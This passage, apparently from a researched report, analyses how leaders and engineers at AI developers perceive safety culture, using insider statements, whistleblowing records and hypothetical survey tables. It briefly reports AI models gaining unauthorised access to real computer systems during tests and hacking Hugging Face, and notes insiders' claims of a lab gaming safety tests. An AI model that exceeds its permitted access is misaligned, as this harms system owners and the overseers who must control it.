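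Employers' support for the statement makes the signatures harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Employees took little risk in signing a text their employer supported, and some may have thought signing would look good. Others may not have signed because they found the text too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop, criticized it as "softpedaling".

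### Do senior people worry more?

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in posts on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the posts and two replies from current Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

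The other reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads another safety research team there and was writing in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

This is the most direct public statement about how rank relates to beliefs about risk at AI developers, but it is one person's impression. Marks gave no figures, probably knows Anthropic much better than its rivals, and didn't say whether "senior" meant having authority or long experience. Still, he works at Anthropic and meets people at several levels, and the remark was not obviously in his employer's interest.

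Leaders have said similar things in public for years. In 2023, TIME reported, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One Google engineer who signed Pacing the Frontier commented that most industry leaders see an uncomfortably high probability of things going terribly wrong.

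But the pattern is not universal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, says that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI. Coxon also doesn't fit a simple rule about rank, since he had no senior title and was worried enough to leave.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the danger but feel locked in a race. The signing rates fit this description, although they could also reflect how hard the organisers recruited at each company. If Coxon is right, a study that pooled the two companies could mistake a difference between employers for a difference between ranks if it included more senior people from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

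Hubinger's and Coxon's fears also don't show how views at AI developers compare with those in the rest of the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That is about half of Hubinger's minimum, even though the survey's question wasn't limited to the next decade. But the survey is four years old and covered researchers in general, so it can't show what a typical engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI thinks today.

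### Why this points to a reverse gap without establishing one

In a reverse gap, leaders rate their company lower than staff do, whereas Marks was writing about the technology. His remark is still a reason to think a reverse gap more likely, because people who think AI is more dangerous will tend to expect more of their employer. Frightened executives could therefore give lower scores than their engineers on a question such as "Does this company take enough precautions?"

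Hubinger's post comes closest to an example. Hubinger, who runs a team at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than humans behaves as intended) and isn't clearly on track to get one. His assessment is negative, but nobody knows how his team or the company's other engineers would answer the same question. They might agree with him or be harsher.

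Leaders may also fear AI greatly and still think highly of their own company, as Ruth did in the earlier example. Anthropic's leaders have a particular reason to do so. Coxon described a theory at the company that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic should try to get there first. An executive who believes this could be terrified of AI and still give Anthropic top marks. The perception gap would then be positive, as it is in most hospitals.

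Coxon's views show how much the wording of a question matters. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", yet he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later under pressure to race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. On a survey, Coxon would presumably have given an unfavourable answer if asked whether his employer was acting responsibly, but a favourable one if asked whether he had seen it cut corners to beat a rival.

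Public statements may not show what leaders believe. After the Challenger accident, Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own figure. AI executives' statements raise the same problem, though they are alarming rather than reassuring. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics suspect companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". An anonymous survey that asked executives and engineers the same question would be better evidence than either claim.

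### What insiders said about their companies in 2024

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, writes that Gladstone's researchers spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee described a lab that took what the report called a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another said their lab could not contain a human-level AI, even though it expected to build one soon. Someone with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests.

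These are perceptions of safety climate, and several concern management. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said it was hard to overstate how concerned some staff were about the way management's incentives affected key decisions. But Gladstone named neither the people nor their companies, so readers can't tell whether the complaints came from four labs or mostly from one. The published accounts also don't give the number of employees who had no complaints.

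Harris also said that the people who track the risks most closely are often the most concerned, which is a different pattern from the one Marks described. A junior tester may follow the risks more closely than a vice-president, so a survey would need to record each person's rank and what they work on.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike was a senior manager criticising the executives above him, so the disagreement was not simply between leaders and staff. If OpenAI had run a survey that month and counted him as a leader, his answers would have narrowed the measured gap between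 the two groups. Leike now works at Anthropic and signed Pacing the Frontier.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements often stop them. They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

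The Right to Warn letter mainly concerns psychological safety, and the way people signed it is also evidence on the subject. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Only a quarter of the first signatories of Pacing the Frontier were anonymous, but that 2026 statement had the support of the signatories' employers, whereas the 2024 letter criticised its signatories' employers. The lower share therefore does not show that staff had become less afraid of speaking up.

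### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's evidence

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps employees of AI companies who want to raise concerns, has interviewed and surveyed such employees about their companies' internal reporting channels. Most did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. One told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

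Those two employees describe weak psychological safety. Not knowing the policy is a different and possibly less serious problem, because someone who trusts their manager may never have needed to look up the formal procedure.

In 2026 AIWI also published a collection of cases in which insiders had spoken up. It includes 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. According to a disclosure from February 2026, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information. If that is accurate, some employees may now hesitate to criticise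 the company in writing, including in a staff survey.

AIWI says anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, but its figures are weak evidence for this. It published 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed, so the balance between named and anonymous cases depends on which ones it chose. The figures may also reflect growth in the number of journalists covering AI and people working in it.

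Some of the 16 cases concern matters other than safety, such as slow progress in building data centres, and one case involved more than 30 current and former xAI workers. The number of cases is therefore not a count of safety failures or of unhappy employees. AIWI drew on published sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to which company has the worst climate. Suppose one in every 500 employees who are unhappy about safety talks to a journalist. A company with 10,000 employees, 10% of them unhappy, would produce two leaks, as would a company with 2,000 employees, half of them unhappy. xAI's five cases may therefore be more worrying than OpenAI's six if xAI has far fewer employees, although leaks about a famous owner may be easier to publish.

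AIWI's current survey, developed with Coventry University, could provide better evidence. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. AIWI says the core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels exist for raising them. The university's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions.

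An anonymous survey of this kind has to keep out people who don't work at the companies. AIWI uses four checks:

- It recruits people through particular routes, which gives a first indication of who they are and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how respondents move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations could answer.
- It removes contradictory answers afterwards.

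These checks should stop casual impostors, though probably not a former employee with a grudge. They also seem to conflict with AIWI's privacy promise of "no metadata collection", since AIWI says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, such as recording completion times but not internet addresses, but a cautious engineer would still want to hear it before answering.

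Even a successful survey of this design would not measure the gap between how leaders and staff see risk. Respondents volunteer, so nobody can calculate a response rate. They can leave any question blank, including the one about their employer. AIWI says it won't compare companies, and comparing leaders with staff is not among its stated aims. It has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

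### What the companies say and publish

The companies describe their own arrangements more favourably, and some of their claims can be verified. According to Huamani, Anthropic recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work after their models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

Some companies have also made it easier to complain. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after criticism of its agreements with departing staff. Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024 and later published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. AIWI, which had campaigned for publication, praised Anthropic's decision.

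The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of AI companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, using public documents and the companies' own answers. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies scored between 0 and 0.5, partly because missing information counted as zero. These scores rate the written policies, and an engineer might not trust even a well-written one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

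All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking retaliation or whether people who report are satisfied. The institute also looks for an anonymous survey of whether staff feel able to raise safety concerns, but no developer appears to have published one, with or without a breakdown by rank. A company may have run one privately. Many large employers survey their staff every year, so it would be surprising if none of these companies had asked about safety.

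Anthropic already has the experience to survey its staff about safety. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use its Claude models in their work, and published the findings. It recruited them through internal channels and by contacting employees directly, and could do the same for a survey that asks whether safety tests finish before a release.

### People who leave, sign or leak

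People who resign in protest are unhappier than the colleagues who stay, so their accounts make a company look worse than a survey of all its staff would. Their departure can also improve the company's later survey results, even if it has done nothing for safety. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is careless, and 40 of those 200 resign. The share of critics in a staff survey would fall from 20% to 17% (160 of the remaining 960).

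The fear of losing money can keep both current and former staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to lead the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which put at risk shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. Most people would find that hard to do. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would drop such clauses and release most former employees from them, so silence since then is somewhat better evidence that people are content than it was before.

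Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to accuse him of trying to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. His statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is probably the best public evidence in the company's favour, because he is a critic with no obvious reason to defend it. But he was there only briefly, and a researcher who trains models may not see how test results are handled before a launch.

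Leaks contain almost only bad news, because journalists don't publish stories about tests that ran as planned and that the company acted on. Letters have a different bias, since they show who agrees with a particular text but not what everyone else thinks. At Anthropic, which had the highest signing rate of the three companies, about 90% of employees had not signed by the first evening. Some may disagree with the statement, and others may have been busy that day.

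## What would a gap between leaders and engineers signal?

A perception gap shows that leaders and engineers describe their company differently, but not who is right or why they differ. There are at least six plausible explanations, and several could be true at the same company. They would produce gaps on different questions, so a company would learn more from knowing which questions have the widest gaps than from the average gap.

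### Bad news that stops on the way up

Engineers may know about a problem and not tell the people who could fix it. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken call this "organizational silence". They trace it to managers who fear negative feedback and assume, often without saying so, that staff are self-interested and management knows best. Such managers seldom ask for opinions and react badly to unwelcome ones, so staff conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Executives may then mistake the silence for agreement.

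Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from finance, consulting and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. That figure includes anyone who had felt this even once, though they had been in their jobs for four years on average, and about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Some could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. At an AI developer, such an engineer might report a failed test but never mention that the schedule always leaves too little time for testing.

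If staff filter bad news, the gap should be wide on statements such as "problems reach decision-makers" and narrow on "the rules are clear", because executives can read the rules for themselves. The gap should also grow with each layer of management between the two groups.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes AI researchers with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars who openly criticise their employers' strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had attacked. But few employees are as hard to replace as these researchers, and a contractor who rates a model's answers doesn't have their leverage.

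Even safety researchers may now be more careful about what they say. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had worked on the investigation into how AI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three also warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. The firings may discourage colleagues from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff can exaggerate the danger of doing so, as Morrison and Milliken point out. If someone disagrees with a decision and then misses a promotion, rumours may link the two. Staff can therefore stop telling leaders bad news even at a company that has never punished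 anyone for it.

### Leaders who rate their own work

An executive who is asked whether management puts safety first is rating her own performance. *Perceptual differences in nursing implementation leadership and climate* (Shuman, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison, though not about safety. It compared how 22 nurse managers and 261 of their nurses answered questions about support for evidence-based care. The researchers expected managers to give higher scores, either because people flatter themselves or because managers know more about their own efforts than their staff do.

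The gap was wider where managers gave higher scores. Some of that link is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated partly from the managers' scores. Shuman and colleagues concluded that it is "still unclear" why such differences exist.

It would be wrong to treat staff's answers as the correct ones. *Relating Cultural Distance to Self-Other Agreement of Leader–Observer Dyads* reports earlier findings that leaders' ratings of themselves and observers' ratings of them correlate at only 0.14 to 0.56. Researchers used to blame the leaders for this, but the paper describes a more recent view that both sides may be inaccurate. An engineer who dislikes the chief executive, for example, may let that affect every answer.

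If self-flattery is the cause, the gap should be widest on questions about management. The *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* partly fits this prediction. After adjustment, managers were significantly more positive about senior leadership and resources, but not about whether they had seen or done anything unsafe. However, they were no more positive about blame, which doesn't fit, because punishing mistakes is largely up to management.

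### Policy at the top, practice below

Leaders and staff may both describe accurately what they see. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) distinguishes the policies and procedures that top managers set from supervisors' practices in carrying them out. Procedures rarely cover every situation, so supervisors have some discretion. In the paper's example, a supervisor tells workers to ignore certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. An executive who has read the procedures and a worker who has heard the supervisor would give different accounts of the same company.

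Zohar and Luria found that company-wide climate was related to safe behaviour only through the climate of the work group. They argue that supervisors praise or criticise workers daily, while pay rises and promotions are distant and uncertain. They also found that climates varied less from group to group when formal procedures left supervisors less discretion. Much of the work at an AI developer is new, so its research managers probably have a lot of discretion.

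If this explanation is right, executives and engineers would agree that the safety framework requires tests before a release. They would disagree about whether people still do the tests properly when a deadline is close, and engineers' answers would vary from team to team. This overlaps with filtering, because executives can only keep believing that the tests are done properly if nobody tells them otherwise.

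### Different information

Leaders and staff also know different things. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture* surveyed 217 people in Norwegian operating theatres. Among those without leadership responsibility, 30.8% answered "I don't know" to questions about reporting safety events, compared with 3% of leaders. Leaders chose that answer more often on handoffs between shifts and units, by 30% to 21.5%, but the survey included only 33 leaders, so this difference could easily be chance.

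Executives at an AI developer may know about security incidents or talks with governments that most engineers don't, while engineers know which tests actually ran. Insiders quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Someone who works on a public product may know little about how those models behave in tests.

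Private information can raise or lower an executive's rating of the company. An executive who knows of an undisclosed break-in would probably rate security lower than the engineers do. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Someone who knew about that delay would have a reason to rate the company higher. Daniel, the hypothetical engineer, couldn't credit his company for delaying the release if he never learned the reason.

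The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Shuman and colleagues expected experienced nurses to agree more with their managers, because they would know more of what managers know. Instead, gaps were wider where nurses had more years in the profession. Longer service on the same unit went with a narrower gap, but only in views of how knowledgeable the manager was.

### Who joins and who owns shares

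People choose their employer, which then gives them a financial reason to think well of it. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market valuation near $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026) describes both companies as racing to go public while admitting they could lose control of their models. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

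Money creates a perception gap only if it affects leaders and engineers differently. If owning shares makes everyone's answers ten points more favourable, both groups' scores are too high but the gap stays the same. Rank is also a poor guide to financial stake, since a researcher may own more shares than her manager. A survey could compare people of the same rank with different financial stakes. Anonymity would help with people who hide their doubts, but not with those who have persuaded themselves that they have none.

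Self-selection might also explain why senior people seem more worried about the technology. Curi notes that many of these companies began as idealistic research labs. Perhaps people who feared AI joined early and are now senior, while later recruits came for the pay or the interesting work. In that case, belief that AI is hazardous would correlate more strongly with the year a person joined than with their rank. No published study appears to have tested this.

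### Different beliefs about the technology

People who fear AI more will want more precautions, and this alone can produce a gap between leaders and engineers. Suppose that, among leaders and engineers alike, 40% of those who expect a catastrophe agree that "this company takes enough precautions", compared with 70% of those who don't. If 60% of leaders but only 20% of engineers expect a catastrophe, then 52% of leaders and 64% of engineers will agree, a reverse gap of −12 points.

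It is unclear which group is more worried. If concern rises with seniority, as Marks says, leaders may be more worried than engineers. But Mills reports that employees of several frontier AI companies feel their executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are. The two claims may describe different companies or different groups of executives. The employees may also mean that executives understand the danger in the abstract but underestimate how hard the newest models are to control. Neither claim comes from a representative sample.

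Staff also disagree with one another. According to Mills, some insiders think researchers can find a way to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. The two groups could easily give different scores to the same precautions.

### The pattern each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern of answers that would point to each explanation. The patterns follow from the mechanisms above, but nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

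| Explanation | Wide gap on | Narrow gap on | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff filter bad news | "Problems reach decision-makers" | "The rules are clear" | Staff fear speaking up or think it pointless; the gap grows with each layer of management |
| Leaders rate their own work | "Management puts safety first" | "Colleagues on my team help each other to work safely" | Leaders are less favourable about things they don't run |
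| Leaders see policy, staff see practice | "We finish the required tests even when a deadline is close" | "The rules require tests before a release" | Large differences between teams |
| Leaders and staff have different information | Subjects that only one group sees, such as security incidents | Subjects that both groups see | Many "don't know" answers; the gap can have either sign |
| People select themselves or have money at stake | "This company is more responsible than its rivals" | "The last release waited for its test results" | Answers follow joining date or shareholdings more closely than rank |
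| Leaders and staff have different hazard beliefs | "We take enough precautions" | "The last release waited for its test results" | The gap shrinks among people with the same hazard belief |

An average gap would hide these patterns. Here are two invented companies, both with an average gap of +20 points:

| Statement | Gap at company X | Gap at company Y |
|---|---|---|
| "The rules are clear" | +4 | +6 |
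| "Problems reach decision-makers" | +40 | +12 |
| "We take enough precautions" | +16 | +50 |
| "The last release waited for its test results" | +20 | +12 |

Company X should suspect that bad news isn't reaching its executives. At company Y, leaders and engineers give fairly similar accounts of events but disagree about how much safety is enough, so differences in their beliefs about the hazards or in their financial stakes are more likely causes of the gap. In this case, the engineers would fear the technology more than the leaders do.

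### Four results an AI developer might get

Researchers who compare managers with their teams often sort the managers into four groups. *Manager–Team (Dis)agreement on Stress-Preventive Behaviours* calls them over-estimators, under-estimators, "in-agreement good" and "in-agreement poor". Comparing leaders with engineers at an AI developer could produce any of these four results.

If leaders rate safety culture more positively than staff do, the company fits the pattern usually found in hospitals. This doesn't prove that leaders are complacent, since staff may not know about recent improvements. A gap of the same size is more alarming when the staff score is low. A wide gap is most worrying when it concerns events that someone can check. For example, if 90% of executives but only 50% of testers say that the last release waited for its test results, the company can look up the dates.

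If leaders are more worried than staff, they may, like Ruth, be worried only about the technology, as in this invented example:

| Statement | Leaders who agree | Engineers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years" | 60% | 30% |
| "Problems reach decision-makers" | 85% | 55% |

These leaders are twice as likely as their engineers to expect a catastrophe, yet the perception gap is +30 points. A company that read only the first row might be reassured by its leaders' caution and miss that almost half its engineers don't think problems reach the top.

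A true reverse gap might be a good sign. In *Manager–Team (Dis)agreement on Stress-Preventive Behaviours*, a study of 38 mental health teams, employees rated the culture higher where supervisors under-rated their own leadership than where they over-rated it. But the same employees rated both the supervisor and the culture, so their general mood could explain both ratings. At an AI developer, a reverse gap could also mean that executives know about incidents they haven't disclosed, or that they see problems but feel unable to act. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Executives who think that way could rate their own company poorly for years without changing it.

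Agreement at a high score is the easiest result to misread. Let *T* be the score that a well-informed outsider would give the company, *C* an error that leaders and staff share, and *l* and *s* the errors particular to each group. The leaders' score is then *T* + *C* + *l* and the staff's score is *T* + *C* + *s*, so the gap is

(*T* + *C* + *l*) − (*T* + *C* + *s*) = *l* − *s*.

The gap no longer contains *T* or *C*, so it can't show how safe the company is or whether everyone there is too optimistic. A gap of zero is equally consistent with an excellent company and with one where everyone has come to see four days of testing as normal.

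Leaders and staff may both give high scores because they share the same complacency. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. People discounted incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design and because operators and regulators misjudged the risks. Kroll and colleagues also describe how organisations gradually come to accept departures from their own standards, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster. But staff who aren't complacent could also give high scores if they don't trust the survey to be anonymous. Release records or outside tests would be better evidence than repeating the survey.

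When both groups give low scores, leaders already believe something is wrong. They may lack the time or money to fix it, be unwilling to fall behind a rival, or not know how to fix it. Mills reports that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, so even a careful company could get a low score on "we can control the models we build". The lack of such solutions would not excuse an equally low score on "we finish our tests before a release".

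### Gaps between safety and product teams

Rank may not be the main division at an AI developer. In this invented company, leaders and staff appear to agree perfectly about whether problems reach decision-makers:

| Area | Leaders who agree | Staff who agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 6 of 10 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +20 |
| Product | 15 of 20 (75%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | −5 |
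| Both together | 21 of 30 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0 |

The largest difference is the 40 points between safety staff and product staff, and it doesn't appear in the bottom row. The average can also change without anyone changing their mind. If the company hired another 600 product staff with the same views, the staff score would rise to 76% and the reported gap would reverse to −6 points.

Safety teams may rate the company's safety culture lower because the company chose people who worry for those roles. Finding faults is also their job, so they will know of more faults than their colleagues do, even at a good company. Each team's answers deserve the most weight on what it sees firsthand. For example, testers' reports that nobody acts on their results are strong evidence, unlike their opinions of how product staff handle complaints.

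The two teams may also have different reasons to keep quiet. The people OpenAI fired in October worked on its safety team, so any chilling effect would probably be stronger there than among engineers who work on a payments page. A single company-wide score for psychological safety could hide this difference.

As in hospitals, it is fairer to compare leaders with staff in their own area before calculating a company-wide gap. Executives responsible for every area have no single matching group of staff, so their answers are best compared with each team's separately.

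### How to tell the explanations apart

One survey can suggest an explanation for the gap but rarely confirm it. An easy addition is to ask leaders to guess how engineers will answer. Suppose 85% of leaders say that problems reach decision-makers, and only 50% of engineers agree. If leaders guessed that about 85% of engineers would agree, they don't know about the engineers' doubts. If they guessed 50%, they know about the doubts and think the engineers are wrong, as managers at BP's Toledo refinery did.

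An investigator could look for filtering directly by tracing who learned of each of a few known problems, and when. If engineers knew about a broken safeguard in March and the executives heard in June, the investigator can find the person or meeting where the news was held up. Comparing test dates with release dates would show whether practice follows policy.

A company could test whether its engineers and executives answer differently because they have different information. It would brief a randomly chosen half of its engineers on recent security incidents and release decisions, then survey everyone. If the briefed engineers' answers are closer to the executives' than the other engineers' answers are, different information explains part of the gap. But a company may be reluctant to share its most sensitive incidents this widely, and the briefed engineers may rate it more favorably because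 they feel flattered to be told.

It is harder to tell whether leaders answer differently because of their position or because of the kind of person who gets promoted. Comparing people who joined in the same year would help, as would surveying the same people before and after promotion. If engineers become more positive only after they become managers, the new position is the likelier cause. Few companies promote enough people in a year for that before-and-after comparison to be conclusive.

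Interviews can reveal causes that researchers hadn't thought of. In *Are Construction Managers from Mars and Workers from Venus?*, researchers found a large gap in safety perceptions on building sites and asked managers and workers to explain it. One participant said that workers are often the first to point out hazards, while managers know the rules better. Others mentioned language barriers and generational differences. These are participants' theories, so they are more useful for choosing what to test next than for establishing what caused the gap.

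Different explanations for the gap call for different remedies. AHRQ reports that the researchers who conducted the survey of 92 hospitals recommended encouraging staff to speak up to senior managers and having senior managers communicate more with staff. The first makes sense if staff filter bad news, and the second, at least in part, if the two groups have different information. The wrong remedy could do harm. If engineers are afraid to report problems and executives respond with a presentation about how safe the company is, the engineers will probably conclude that nobody wants to hear from them.

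Some interpretations of a gap don't have good evidence behind them yet. Without published results from other AI developers, a company can't say whether a gap of +15 points is wide for its industry. It also can't treat a reverse gap as proof of honest leadership. Hospital staff's answers track harm better than managers' do, but a company can't assume from this that its engineers are right, because engineers get far less feedback on their fears of a catastrophe than nurses get on their judgement of a ward.

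## What should an AI developer ask its staff?

An AI developer should mostly ask its staff about things they have seen, such as whether the safety tests finished before the last release. It should also ask a few questions about fear, because records don't capture it, and separate questions about how dangerous staff think AI is. Outside bodies have begun to suggest staff surveys to these companies, but their proposed questions cover only a small part of this.

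### What outside bodies suggest

Companies that make general-purpose AI can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (July 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most severe risks.

The measure gives seven examples of what indicates such a culture. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most advanced models), aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework. The other six are:

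- leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff
- people can challenge decisions about systemic risk
- those who assess the risks have enough independence and no incentive to play them down
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year
- it does not retaliate against people who give information about systemic risks to the authorities

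The measure joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory can comply without running a survey. It also sets no pass mark or timetable for surveys. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

A company could do well on all three survey findings and still ignore every concern. Its staff would know where to report a problem, feel comfortable reporting it, and understand the framework the company was breaking. The example about acting on reports covers this gap, but the measure doesn't suggest asking staff whether the company acts on them.

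In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the indicator for reporting culture describes best practice as including at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Best practice also includes no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months, few leaks, leaders who praise internal critics, and a public promise not to enforce old confidentiality agreements on safety matters.

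The index cites no staff survey for any of the nine companies it grades. It relies on public events instead:

| Company | Main evidence on reporting culture |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in 2024; endorsed a Californian law that protects whistleblowers; no known retaliation since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | Resignations over safety and disputes over exit agreements up to 2024; in January 2026, dismissed an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
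| Google DeepMind | Several employment claims against Google, including one from an AI engineer who had protested against military work; Google disputes his account |
| Meta | An arbitration ruling, which Meta sought, bars a former director from promoting her memoir |
| xAI | A leak about a project that asked staff to record their faces to train its model |
| Alibaba Cloud | In 2021, Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault, citing false information |
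| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | No public record of any case |

Several of these cases have nothing to do with AI safety, and none shows how a typical employee feels. The empty record at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral could mean that staff are content or too frightened to talk. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's dismissals in October. Even a mediocre survey would add some evidence of how typical employees feel.

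*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, one of which is risk culture. A framework earns credit for promising to build a risk culture or for including parts of one, such as risk training and safety drills. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on this criterion. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for safety drills and for interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security.

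xAI also scored 50%, partly because its framework says that it may survey employees. However, that survey would ask for their views on important future developments in AI. xAI could run it every month and learn nothing about whether its staff trust its safety tests.

A company's score depends heavily on which aspect of culture a criterion covers. NVIDIA scored 10% on a separate criterion for speaking up. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on speaking up and zero on risk culture. SaferAI, the organisation behind the evaluation, had helped write G42's framework. All these scores are based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Risk culture also makes up less than 1% of the overall score, so improving it would gain a company little in this evaluation.

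### How a company can pass at 70% with frightened testers

Suppose a company of 1,000 people puts the institute's statement to all its staff and everyone answers:

| Group | Staff | Agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | 900 | 675 | 75% |
| Safety evaluators | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 705 | 70.5% |

The company passes, although 70 of its 100 evaluators, whose job is to find dangerous abilities in its models, don't agree with the statement. With agreement from another 25 general staff, it would pass even if no evaluators agreed.

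A developer would do better to apply the pass mark separately to each group that does hazardous work. BP's operators at Texas City and Toledo would have failed on the Baker panel's question about challenging management without fear, because more than 30% of them gave unfavourable answers. Operators at the other three refineries could have passed, depending on how many gave neutral answers. This doesn't show that the rule can predict accidents, because the panel ran its survey after the Texas City explosion.

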